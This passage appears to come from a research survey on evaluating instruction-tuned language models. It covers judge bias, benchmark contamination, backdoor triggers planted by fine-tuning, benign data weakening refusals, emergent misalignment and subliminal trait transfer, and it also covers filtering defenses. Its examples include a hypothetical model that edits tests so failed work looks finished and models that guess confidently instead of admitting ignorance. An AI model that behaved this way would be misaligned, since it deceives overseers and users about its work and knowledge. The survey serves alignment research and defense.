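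A smaller study, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. The researchers tuned two small models on dental coaching examples written by Claude Sonnet 5, and none of the five judges met their criterion for favouring the source of the training data. However, the test had only 200 scenarios, and the criterion required a clear effect in both tuned models, so the study could easily have missed a modest bias.

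### A judge's preference for its own text

Preference leakage differs from self-preference, in which a judge favours its own responses. With leakage, the judge scores another model's text, so barring models from judging themselves doesn't prevent it.

Self-preference bias is hard to measure because a strong judge may prefer its own responses for their quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that plain win rates can't separate bias from better quality. A fairer test keeps the responses fixed and changes the judge.

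Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *Who Judges Matters* to look for a related bias, a judge's preference for other models in its own family. They collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open models. In the table, support is the average share of each comparison that a judge awarded to the family's responses.

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
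|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges are equally biased on this measure. Comparing only how much more each judge supports its own family than the others makes Qwen's judge look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi's look fair, because Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The average bias across all four families was 6.7 points.

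Judges may favor responses from their own model family partly because the text is familiar. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave tokens in their own family's responses about twice the probability, on average, that they gave tokens in other responses. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and for how strict each judge was. That experiment had removed each model's characteristic style, so the result fits the evidence that style matters.

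A judge's recognition of its own text may matter more for self-preference than for leakage. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own text more strongly when they identified it as theirs. But hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions.

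A model can also gain an advantage by writing the test. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 judges by how well they compare conversations that a language model wrote. When Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times and wrote neither set, which makes its lead more credible.

### Test items in generated data

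Contamination means the training data contain test items or close paraphrases of them. Developers usually look for it by searching for long runs of shared words, such as 13 in a row, but a paraphrase can avoid any such match. For example, a reworded version of one school mathematics problem changes the opening from "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" to "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day".

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained models on reworded versions of whole tests. The scores of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 54.8 to 85.9 on MMLU and from 28.7 to 95.3 on GSM8K, about the level of GPT-4. A search for shared ten-word sequences detected none of the reworded questions in a sample from MMLU. This was a worst case, since ordinary training data don't contain an entire test.

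Generated datasets can contain parts of tests. CodeAlpaca has 20,000 programming examples that text-davinci-003 wrote using the Self-Instruct method. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems (12.8%) in it. One of these asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n*, a common beginner's exercise, so the generator may have produced it without copying, though the effect on the score could be the same.

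Contamination can also raise scores on test items that are not in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in the programming test MBPP and for 76% of the problems in another, CodeForces. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

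They then measured the effect on MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems. They split the test into two halves of 125 items, wrote four variants of each item in one half, and replaced 5% of a 10,000-example training set with these 500 variants. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test than models trained on clean data.

Such a gain might reflect a real improvement in reasoning. To check, the researchers gave the models a similar test built from detective stories. Olmo 3's score did not improve, but it was close to chance throughout, so this is weak evidence against a real improvement. In a separate experiment, training on variants of MBPP problems raised Olmo 3's score on HumanEval from 55.3 to 67.0, so the variants apparently taught a skill that carried over to another test.

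Word matching is still in use. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which describes a large set of synthetic textbooks, used a 13-word search and acknowledges that paraphrased test items could remain.

### Seeds drawn from a benchmark

Generated data can resemble a test without containing any of its items, because a generator imitates its seed examples. Honovich and colleagues took all 15 seeds for Unnatural Instructions from the training portion of Super-NaturalInstructions, then tested their models on that collection's test tasks. They also used other tasks from the collection to compare ways of prompting the generator, based on how well the resulting models did.

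The effect became visible when they added reworded versions of the instructions to the training data:

| Test | Original data | With reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.9 | 49.3 |
| T0's held-out tasks | 45.7 | 49.0 |
| BIG-bench Hard, original format | 16.0 | 28.1 |
| LMentry | 42.0 | 50.7 |

The more varied data did better on three of the tests and worse only on Super-NaturalInstructions, which had supplied the seeds. Honovich and colleagues think their models had come to rely on that collection's format. A developer who tested only on Super-NaturalInstructions would have rejected the better dataset.

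Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing their 175 seeds for Self-Instruct without reference to existing datasets. They also measured how closely each seed instruction matched the most similar test instruction. The average ROUGE-L score was 0.21 for Super-NaturalInstructions and 0.34 for the 252 everyday instructions. The first score supports their claim of independence, although the long instructions in Super-NaturalInstructions lower it regardless of their content. The everyday instructions came from the same laboratory as the seeds, so they were a less independent test than Super-NaturalInstructions.

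### Selecting for the score

Even with an unrelated judge and clean data, a score becomes less informative when developers use it to choose between datasets. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good datasets and keeps the one with the best AlpacaEval score. With a standard error of 1.8 points and independent errors, the winner's score will be almost 3 points too high on average. Testing all ten datasets on the same prompts makes the errors correlated, which reduces the excess to about 2 points if the correlation is 0.5.

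New prompts would remove this excess, but they wouldn't correct for the judge's tastes. Say that each dataset's score is its real quality *q* plus a bonus *b* for style that the judge happens to like. If the two vary independently and follow normal distributions, the expected share of a high score's lead over the average that comes from the bonus is

$$
\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_b^2}
$$

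If the standard deviation is 1 point for quality and 2 points for the bonus, the bonus accounts for 80% of the lead. This share falls as the candidates differ more in quality, so the problem is worst when a developer compares datasets of similar quality.

Commercial incentives make the problem worse. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) warn that high win rates have promotional value. They show that a model giving the same irrelevant reply to every prompt could reach an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

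### Restoring independence

The simplest remedy for preference leakage is to use an unrelated judge. *CoEval* (2026) requires judges from companies other than the one that made the model under test. Taken literally, this rule would still let GPT-4o judge a Mistral model tuned on GPT-4o's responses, so the judges also need to be unrelated to the model that generated the training data. Checking this requires knowing which models wrote the data, which many developers don't disclose. When a mixture contains responses from several leading models, there may be no strong unrelated judge left.

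Another option is to have several judges score every model and check whether each judge favours models related to it. This multiplies the amount of judging and can't reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

If a related judge is the only one available, developers can try to correct its verdicts. Li and colleagues tested corrections on pairs of responses that people had already compared, some of them from models related to GPT-4. They measured how much more often the judge's mistakes favoured one side than the other. The difference was 17.8 percentage points without correction and 18.3 when the prompt told the judge to be impartial. Adjusting verdicts by the bias found in similar comparisons reduced it to 7.3. This adjustment requires a separate set of such comparisons and leaves some of the bias.

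Yang and colleagues recommend checking for contamination by finding the training items closest in meaning to each test item, then having a strong model decide whether they pose the same problem. This caught nearly all paraphrases in their trials. The method requires access to the training data and substantial computing. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight graphics processors just to prepare 260 gigabytes of text for the search. Their model judge also missed up to 30% of the duplicates in which the training item covered a broader problem than the test item.

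An easier safeguard is to report results on a second test of the same skill, since a gain on only one test is suspicious. The second test must be easy enough for the model to score well above chance. New test questions give stronger protection, but someone has to write them, and scores on different sets of questions are harder to compare.

Developers can limit the effects of selection by using one set of prompts to choose datasets and another to report results. Splitting AlpacaEval's 805 prompts in half would raise the standard error of the reported win rate from 1.8 to 2.5 points. If the same judge scores both halves, its preferences will still affect the result.

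Correcting for those tastes requires a different kind of measurement, such as grading by experts who don't see the judge's scores. DeShong and colleagues made this the last stage of their procedure because judges that agree with one another can still share a bias. They have not yet done this grading, which they describe as slow and expensive.

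## Why following instructions well is not proof of alignment

Two models, A and B, could give identical responses to every prompt in every published instruction-following benchmark and still behave differently elsewhere. If a user asks for help secretly tracking a former partner's phone, A might refuse while B explains how. If a programming task proves too hard, A might report the failure while B edits the tests so that the task looks finished. A benchmark score depends only on the responses to that benchmark's prompts, so A and B would get the same score on each of these benchmarks, even with a better judge or a correction for response length.

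### What the score has to assume

A developer who concludes from these scores that a model resembles A is making an assumption about generalisation, meaning how far behaviour on some prompts carries over to others. Suppose a share *w* of real requests resembles the test prompts. If the model misbehaves on a share *r*<sub>in</sub> of those requests and a share *r*<sub>out</sub> of all others, its overall rate of misbehaviour is

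$$
r = w\,r_{\text{in}}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{out}}
$$

The benchmark gives evidence only about *r*<sub>in</sub>. If none of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts produced a bad response, *r*<sub>in</sub> is probably below 3/805, or about 0.4%. With *w* = 0.9, the overall rate could still be anywhere from 0 to about 10%. To narrow that range, the developer has to assume that *r*<sub>out</sub> is close to *r*<sub>in</sub>.

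The assumption is unnecessary if the test prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will receive, because then *w* is 1. Otherwise, the assumption is reasonable for an ability that nearly every response uses. A model that writes grammatical English on 805 prompts will almost certainly do so on the next thousand. The assumption is much harder to defend for behaviour that the test never requires, such as refusing a request, since training can alter that behaviour without changing the score. It fails completely if the model behaves differently when a prompt contains a cue that the test prompts lack.

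In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful requests with compliant responses, each request ending in the same three nonsense words, and on 100 examples of ordinary refusals. They then tested the model on other harmful requests. Without the three words, GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness rating to 4.2% of the fine-tuned model's responses, close to the original model's 1.8%. With the words added, the figure was 63.3%. A developer who tested refusals without knowing the words would have seen little difference between the two models.

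### Ordinary instruction data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can also unintentionally change a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on common instruction datasets, including Alpaca and the human-written Dolly. The developers had already trained both models to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of responses that received a 5.

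| Model | Training data | Before | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo tuned on Alpaca, this is a rise from about 18 responses to about 105, far too large to be due to chance. The tuned models remained good at ordinary tasks, so a benchmark of such tasks would not have revealed the problem. Adding refusal examples to the Alpaca data helped only partly. With 1,000 of them, the rate was 22.1%, still four times the starting rate.

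In another experiment, Qi and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe by training it to obey. They wrote ten examples, none with explicitly harmful content, that taught it to put the user's instructions first. After ten passes through them, 87.3% of the model's responses to the harmful requests got the worst rating. None of the moderation tools they tried, including GPT-4, had flagged the examples.

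Later work confirms the result for newer models and shows that it depends on the kind of data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, three times each, using only 1,600 examples per run. They counted a model's refusals as weakened if its compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

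Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, on Dolly in 18, and on a set of programming instructions in 15. Training on medical exam questions never weakened them, and training on school mathematics problems did so in only one of the seven models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started to plan a bank robbery on request after training on Alpaca, but still refused after the same amount of training on mathematics. Changing only the random seed moved the compliance rate by as much as 26 points, so two models trained with the same data and recipe can differ considerably in what they refuse.

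Qi and colleagues had suggested that the cause might be forgotten safety training or a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. To test for forgetting, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each original model's internal activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in every tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

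The difference appeared at the last token before the response, where the distance between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The tuned models therefore still represent the distinction but act on it less. This suggests that they haven't simply forgotten it, though a probe shows only what information the activations contain, not what the model uses.

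All these experiments started with chat models, which already refused some requests and could lose that behavior. A base model rarely refuses requests, and tuning it on a chatbot's responses may make it refuse more often, as happened with Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models. The results therefore matter most to developers who tune an existing assistant further.

### Narrow training with broad effects

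Weaker refusals do harm only when someone makes a harmful request, but in emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow task gives harmful answers to unrelated, harmless questions. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security flaws. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of these answers suggested that AI should enslave humans.

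The 20% figure is probably too high for questions in general, because it comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions Betley's team had registered in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained separate versions of each open model on secure and insecure code, then compared how they completed 240 unfinished sentences. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship" after training on secure code and with a scene of armed revenge after training on insecure code. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it with both random seeds.

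The misalignment also developed late in training. In five of the seven runs that showed it, an earlier version of the model had already learned at least 90% of the coding task without becoming significantly more misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can often avoid the problem by stopping training early. But a developer would have to measure misalignment during training to know when to stop, because the task score barely changes while the misalignment appears.

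The training data don't need to involve code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes similar results with 6,000 questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and personal finance. It reports slightly more misalignment from subtly wrong answers than from obviously wrong ones. These results suggest that errors in instruction data could misalign a model as well as teach it false facts. However, every response in those datasets was deliberately wrong, whereas the errors in a dataset like Self-Instruct's are accidental and mixed with correct responses.

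Even data without bad advice may cause some misalignment. *Position* (2026) reports that when a model trained on unusual aesthetic preferences was asked the eight original questions, 54 of its 918 coherent responses (5.9%) were misaligned. The rate was 4.5% for training on preferences for scatological content. A model judge scored the answers, and at rates this low, part of the result could come from the judge marking strange answers as harmful.

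Models with similar misalignment scores can behave differently, just as models with similar instruction-following scores can. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with almost the same misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions often had very different profiles across these behaviours. They are real counterparts of A and B, except that their scores were only approximately equal.

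### Subliminal learning

A careful reader could have noticed the insecure code and the bad advice. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that contain no visible sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated the effect with the following procedure:

1. They took a model and gave it a trait, for example by prompting it to love owls. This model was the generator, or "teacher".
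2. They had the generator continue sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A program removed every response that did not match a strict format, so that only numbers remained.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these numbers, without the prompt about owls.
5. They asked the tuned model, or "student", for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a summary of the work Nature published in April 2026, reports that the tuned GPT-4.1 model named the generator's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the generator had no favourite. Code and written reasoning transmitted traits too.

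The effect extended from harmless preferences to misalignment. Cloud and colleagues took a generator that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and tuned a model on numbers the generator wrote. The tuned model became misaligned, even though they had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another test, the generator wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct answers with acceptable reasoning. The tuned model still became misaligned.

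The evidence suggests that the traits were not passed on through content the filters missed, a possibility Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Cloud and colleagues found no sign of the traits when they read many examples themselves, and language models could not reliably detect them either. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano generator also passed on its preference for owls to GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. If the numbers had alluded to owls in a way any model could learn, Qwen2.5 should have picked up the preference too. The only two different models between which traits passed were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably started from the same parameters.

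Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. If two models start with the same parameters and one then changes slightly, a small enough step of training the other on the changed model's outputs moves it towards the changed model, whatever the outputs are about.

A simplified version of the argument uses squared error. Let the shared starting parameters be θ and the generator's be θ + δ, with δ small. For a given input, let *J* be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with its parameters. The generator's outputs then differ from the tuned model's by about *J*δ. One gradient step at learning rate η to reduce half the squared difference changes the tuned model's parameters by Δ, where

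$$
\Delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\delta,\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0
$$

The product on the right is never negative, so the step never points away from the generator's parameters, even if the input is a list of numbers and δ came from training on owls. The argument does not hold if the two models start from unrelated parameters. It also covers only one very small step and doesn't predict how far a particular trait will move, which has to be measured in experiments.

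### The dispute over low-rank adapters

Many of those experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each of the model's weight matrices *W*<sub>0</sub> and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

$$
W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA
$$

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and α scales the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter adjusts only 65,536.

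Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that the effect depends on LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 number sequences at different ranks. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles), weak at very low and very high ranks, and absent with full fine-tuning.

They also found that the system prompt had to be the same in training and testing. In one test the generator's favourite animal was the wolf, which the untuned model named 8.9% of the time. After rank-32 training with Qwen's default system prompt, the tuned model named it 50.4% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. Switching on the adapters only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles.

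Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, replied that the pattern across ranks came from using one learning rate for all of them, when low ranks need a higher rate. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 examples, the rank-1 model named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned model.

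Training on 500,000 distinct examples removed most of the difference, and the preference transferred strongly at every rank tested and with full fine-tuning. Repeating a set of 10,000 examples 40 times did not have the same effect. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also observed transfer under full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters.

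The claim that subliminal learning requires LoRA is therefore wrong, but Feng and colleagues did not refute all of Nief and colleagues' case. Feng and colleagues tested their models with the same default system prompt as in training, so they did not test the finding about matching prompts. They also reported each model at the learning rate that gave the most transfer. That is a fair way to test whether transfer can occur, but it overstates how much transfer a developer should expect when choosing a rate for other reasons.

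A shared base model is apparently not essential, but the effect is usually tiny without one. Tang and colleagues compared models trained on number sequences from a biased generator with the highest-scoring control model. Among their small Pythia models, 97% of runs beat the control when the generator and tuned model were the same, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting parameters and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of runs beat it, by a median of 0.8 points.

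Research on prevention has had mixed results. Feng and colleagues found that penalising the size of parameter changes increased transfer, but *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that penalising early changes in the model's predictions reduced it.

### What the experiments show about instruction data

Nobody tunes an assistant on number sequences alone, so the results matter here only if traits also pass through ordinary instructions and responses. Nief and colleagues did not test this, but Feng and colleagues did, using data from an earlier project in which a generator prompted to favour the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan had answered Alpaca's instructions. That project had used a judge, prompted with the target, to remove even subtle references to it. Models trained on the filtered responses still picked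 up the preference, more strongly with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. But researchers later found faint traces of the preference in those responses, which people and model judges could often identify, so better filtering might have stopped some of the transfer.

In *Beyond Owls* (October 2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues reported the clearest result for instruction data, which is that a skill can pass from one model to another through responses unrelated to that skill. They trained a Qwen model to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, raising its accuracy to over 95%, and then had it answer Alpaca instructions. They removed anything related to counting letters or spelling, kept 11,000 examples, and used them to tune a fresh copy of the original model.

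| Training of the model under test | Letter-counting accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.3% |
| Alpaca responses from the original model | 26.6% |
| Alpaca responses from the letter-counting generator | 44.1% |
| The same, with adapters only on the attention layers of both models | 59.8% |

The responses in the second row are a good control because they answered the same 11,000 instructions and differed only in which model wrote them. Practice at answering instructions therefore can't explain the gain. However, the tuned model already had a weaker form of this skill before tuning. It did not learn a harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, from sampled text at all. It learned part of that skill only when it trained on the generator's probabilities for each token, which ordinary instruction datasets don't include.

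Dubiński and colleagues also passed a conditional behaviour from one model to another. They trained a generator to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and tuned a second model on number sequences the generator produced. The second model answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. A benchmark with no women's names in its prompts would not have detected this behaviour.

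Self-Instruct and backtranslation meet the shared-base condition, since each tuned the same base model that generated its data, but Alpaca does not. Current datasets often combine responses from several generators, which may dilute any one model's traits, but none of these experiments tested such a mixture. The experiments also used generators to which researchers had given a single strong trait. It is still unknown whether ordinary generators pass on their weaker, accidental traits to a noticeable degree.

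A developer can't rule out every problem by having an auditor read the examples, even all of them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) similarly reports that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Methods that trace a behaviour back to particular training examples may catch some of what readers miss. Subliminal learning and preference leakage both depend on traces of the generator, but subliminal learning changes what the tuned model does, while preference leakage distorts a judge's score.

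### High scores and confident guesses

Current models can score highly without being honest, even with no special training data to cause it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its overall index, five points above GPT-6 Astra, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also came second for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Yet at maximum effort it guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know.

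Accuracy doesn't measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers 59% of the remaining 40 incorrectly (about 24 questions) and declines the rest, while the second declines all 40. About 28% of the answers the first model gives are then false, compared with none of the second's. A user who can't check the answers would be much better off with the second model.

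Most users understand honesty to include admitting uncertainty, though a wrong guess is not necessarily a lie, because the model may have no reliable internal signal that it doesn't know. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm may have changed the test in between, so the eight-point difference doesn't establish that the newer model guesses more. It does suggest that a clear rise in overall ability didn't greatly reduce guessing.

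### What a failed benchmark shows

One might object that a low score on an instruction-following benchmark is still informative, even if a high score proves little about alignment. A model that can't keep to a word limit probably can't be trusted to obey "don't delete any files" either.

An aligned and capable model should follow harmless instructions, so failure is evidence that something is wrong. Success can be much weaker evidence of alignment, because a model can follow instructions well and still misbehave in many ways. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of aligned models and 80% of misaligned ones pass a benchmark. Passing then multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, while failing multiplies them by 0.05/0.20, or one quarter.

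A failure to follow instructions can have causes other than misalignment. The scoring rule may be at fault, as when a strict program rejects a correct sentence because it is in bold. The model may also lack the ability to do the task, which calls for a different remedy from misalignment. Domingues and colleagues measured capability and coherence alongside misbehaviour because a model damaged by fine-tuning can give alarming answers simply because it is incoherent.

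More instruction-following benchmarks don't help to tell model A from model B, because both give the same responses to all of them. Testing the behaviour in question helps much more. If 95% of aligned models and 30% of misaligned ones would pass a test using harmful requests like those in Qi and colleagues' work, a single pass would roughly triple the odds that a model is aligned.

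## Checks that do not depend on a fixed benchmark

Developers can check where their examples came from, measure how each example affects the model, and compare the model's behaviour before and after tuning, all without relying on a published set of prompts. Some of these checks have found harmful training data that content filters missed, but all of them can fail to detect behaviour that appears only after a cue nobody has tested.

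### Records of origin

For each example, a record of origin lists the model and version that wrote it, the system prompt that model received, any seed example or web page it started from, and the model that scored the result. It should also name each model's base model.

Shared ancestry between the generator and the judge can lead to preference leakage, and shared ancestry between the generator and the tuned model can lead to subliminal learning. Preference leakage is the main risk for a Mistral model tuned on GPT-4o's responses and judged by GPT-4 Turbo, while subliminal learning is the main risk for a Qwen model tuned on responses from a variant of itself and judged by Claude. Product names alone are not enough to detect shared ancestry. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, for example, probably started from the same parameters.

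In Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment, a complete record of how the data was generated would have included the system prompt that made the generator prefer owls. For their misaligned generator, the record would have needed to include the generator's fine-tuning data, which companies rarely publish. Developers can also use records to remove everything a generator wrote if the model later proves faulty, but not to identify which individual examples do harm.

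### Gradient comparison

Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the same push can make an unrelated unsafe response more likely. Let *g*(*z*) be the gradient of the loss on a training example *z*, and *g*(*t*) the gradient on an unsafe response *t*. One small training step on *z* at learning rate η changes the loss on *t* by about

$$
\Delta L(t)\approx-\eta\;g(z)\cdot g(t)
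$$

If the product is positive, the loss on the unsafe response falls and the response becomes more likely, even if *z* looks harmless.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used this idea to filter Tulu 3, an instruction dataset with 939,343 examples:

1. They took 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a public collection, as targets.
2. They calculated gradients for the targets and the training examples with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. To save time, they used only its last four blocks of layers and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers.
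3. They grouped the targets into clusters and scored each training example by its similarity to the nearest cluster.
4. They removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and tuned several models on the rest.

Calculating the gradients for the training examples took about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. The table shows how often the tuned models complied with harmful requests under GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to each request.

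| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and amounts to 10.7 percentage points for Qwen. Removing data at random did not help the three smaller models, so their improvement did not come simply from training on less data. Scores on ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

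The filter also removed examples meant to make models safer, including 39% of one safety-training subset and 41% of another. One of these examples plainly refused a harmful request. Unsafe responses and refusals often concern the same subjects, which may explain why their gradients are similar. When the researchers removed 40% of the data instead of 20%, Llama 3.2 complied with harmful requests 39.0% of the time, slightly more than with no filtering.

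Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients connect insecure code to the broader misalignment it can cause. They measured how often a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one, where guessing gives 50%. The rate was 86.5% for a misaligned Mistral model and 60.4% for a misaligned Qwen model, compared with 43.1% and 55.2% for the same models before they trained on insecure code. The method might therefore help explain emergent misalignment after training, but these results give little reason to expect it to flag the code beforehand.

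### Projection onto a compliance direction

*DataShield* measures activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, instead of gradients. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, like Cao and colleagues, trace weakened refusals to greater compliance, not to a failure to recognise harmful requests. The method looks for examples that push a model towards compliance:

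1. Take 100 harmful prompts, each with one response that complies and one that refuses.
2. At each layer, average the activations over the compliant responses and subtract the average over the refusals. The result is the compliance direction, *v*.
3. Choose the layer that best separates the two kinds of response.
4. For each training example, compare the activations *h* for its response *y*′ with those for the original model's own response *y*, and measure the difference along *v*, scaled to length 1:

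$$
\text{shift}=\big(h(y')-h(y)\big)\cdot v
$$

5. Remove the examples with the largest shifts.

Generating a response to every prompt would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues replaced *h*(*y*) with the activation at the prompt's last token. Scoring 10,000 examples took half an hour on one GPU, compared with 3.5 hours for an earlier gradient method.

They removed 20% of samples of 10,000 examples from Alpaca and Dolly. These are the rates of harmful responses on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests:

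| Model | Data | Before tuning | Tuned on all the data | Tuned on the filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| | Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| | Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| | Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

Filtering helped every time, but most of the models were still far less safe than before tuning. The unfiltered result for Qwen on Dolly may be a copying error, because it matches the figures for a rival method on Llama 3 across all three safety benchmarks.

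The highest-ranked examples were mostly long answers to open-ended questions. They included advice on pretending to be ill to skip school, but also a harmless reflection on being a parent. Users want good answers to open-ended questions, and Zhang and colleagues measured only safety after filtering, so it is unclear how much filtering reduces the model's usefulness. Reddy and colleagues' filter tended to remove short, direct tasks instead, so the two methods don't yet support a general rule about which kinds of example are risky.

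### Filtering after a failed safety test

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, filter data only when there is evidence of a problem. The developer tunes the model on all the data and runs a safety test. If the model fails, the method scores each example *x* by

$$
\text{harm}(x)=g\big(\nabla L(x)\big)\cdot\nabla S,\qquad S=\text{logit}(\text{“I”})-\text{logit}(\text{“Sure”})
$$

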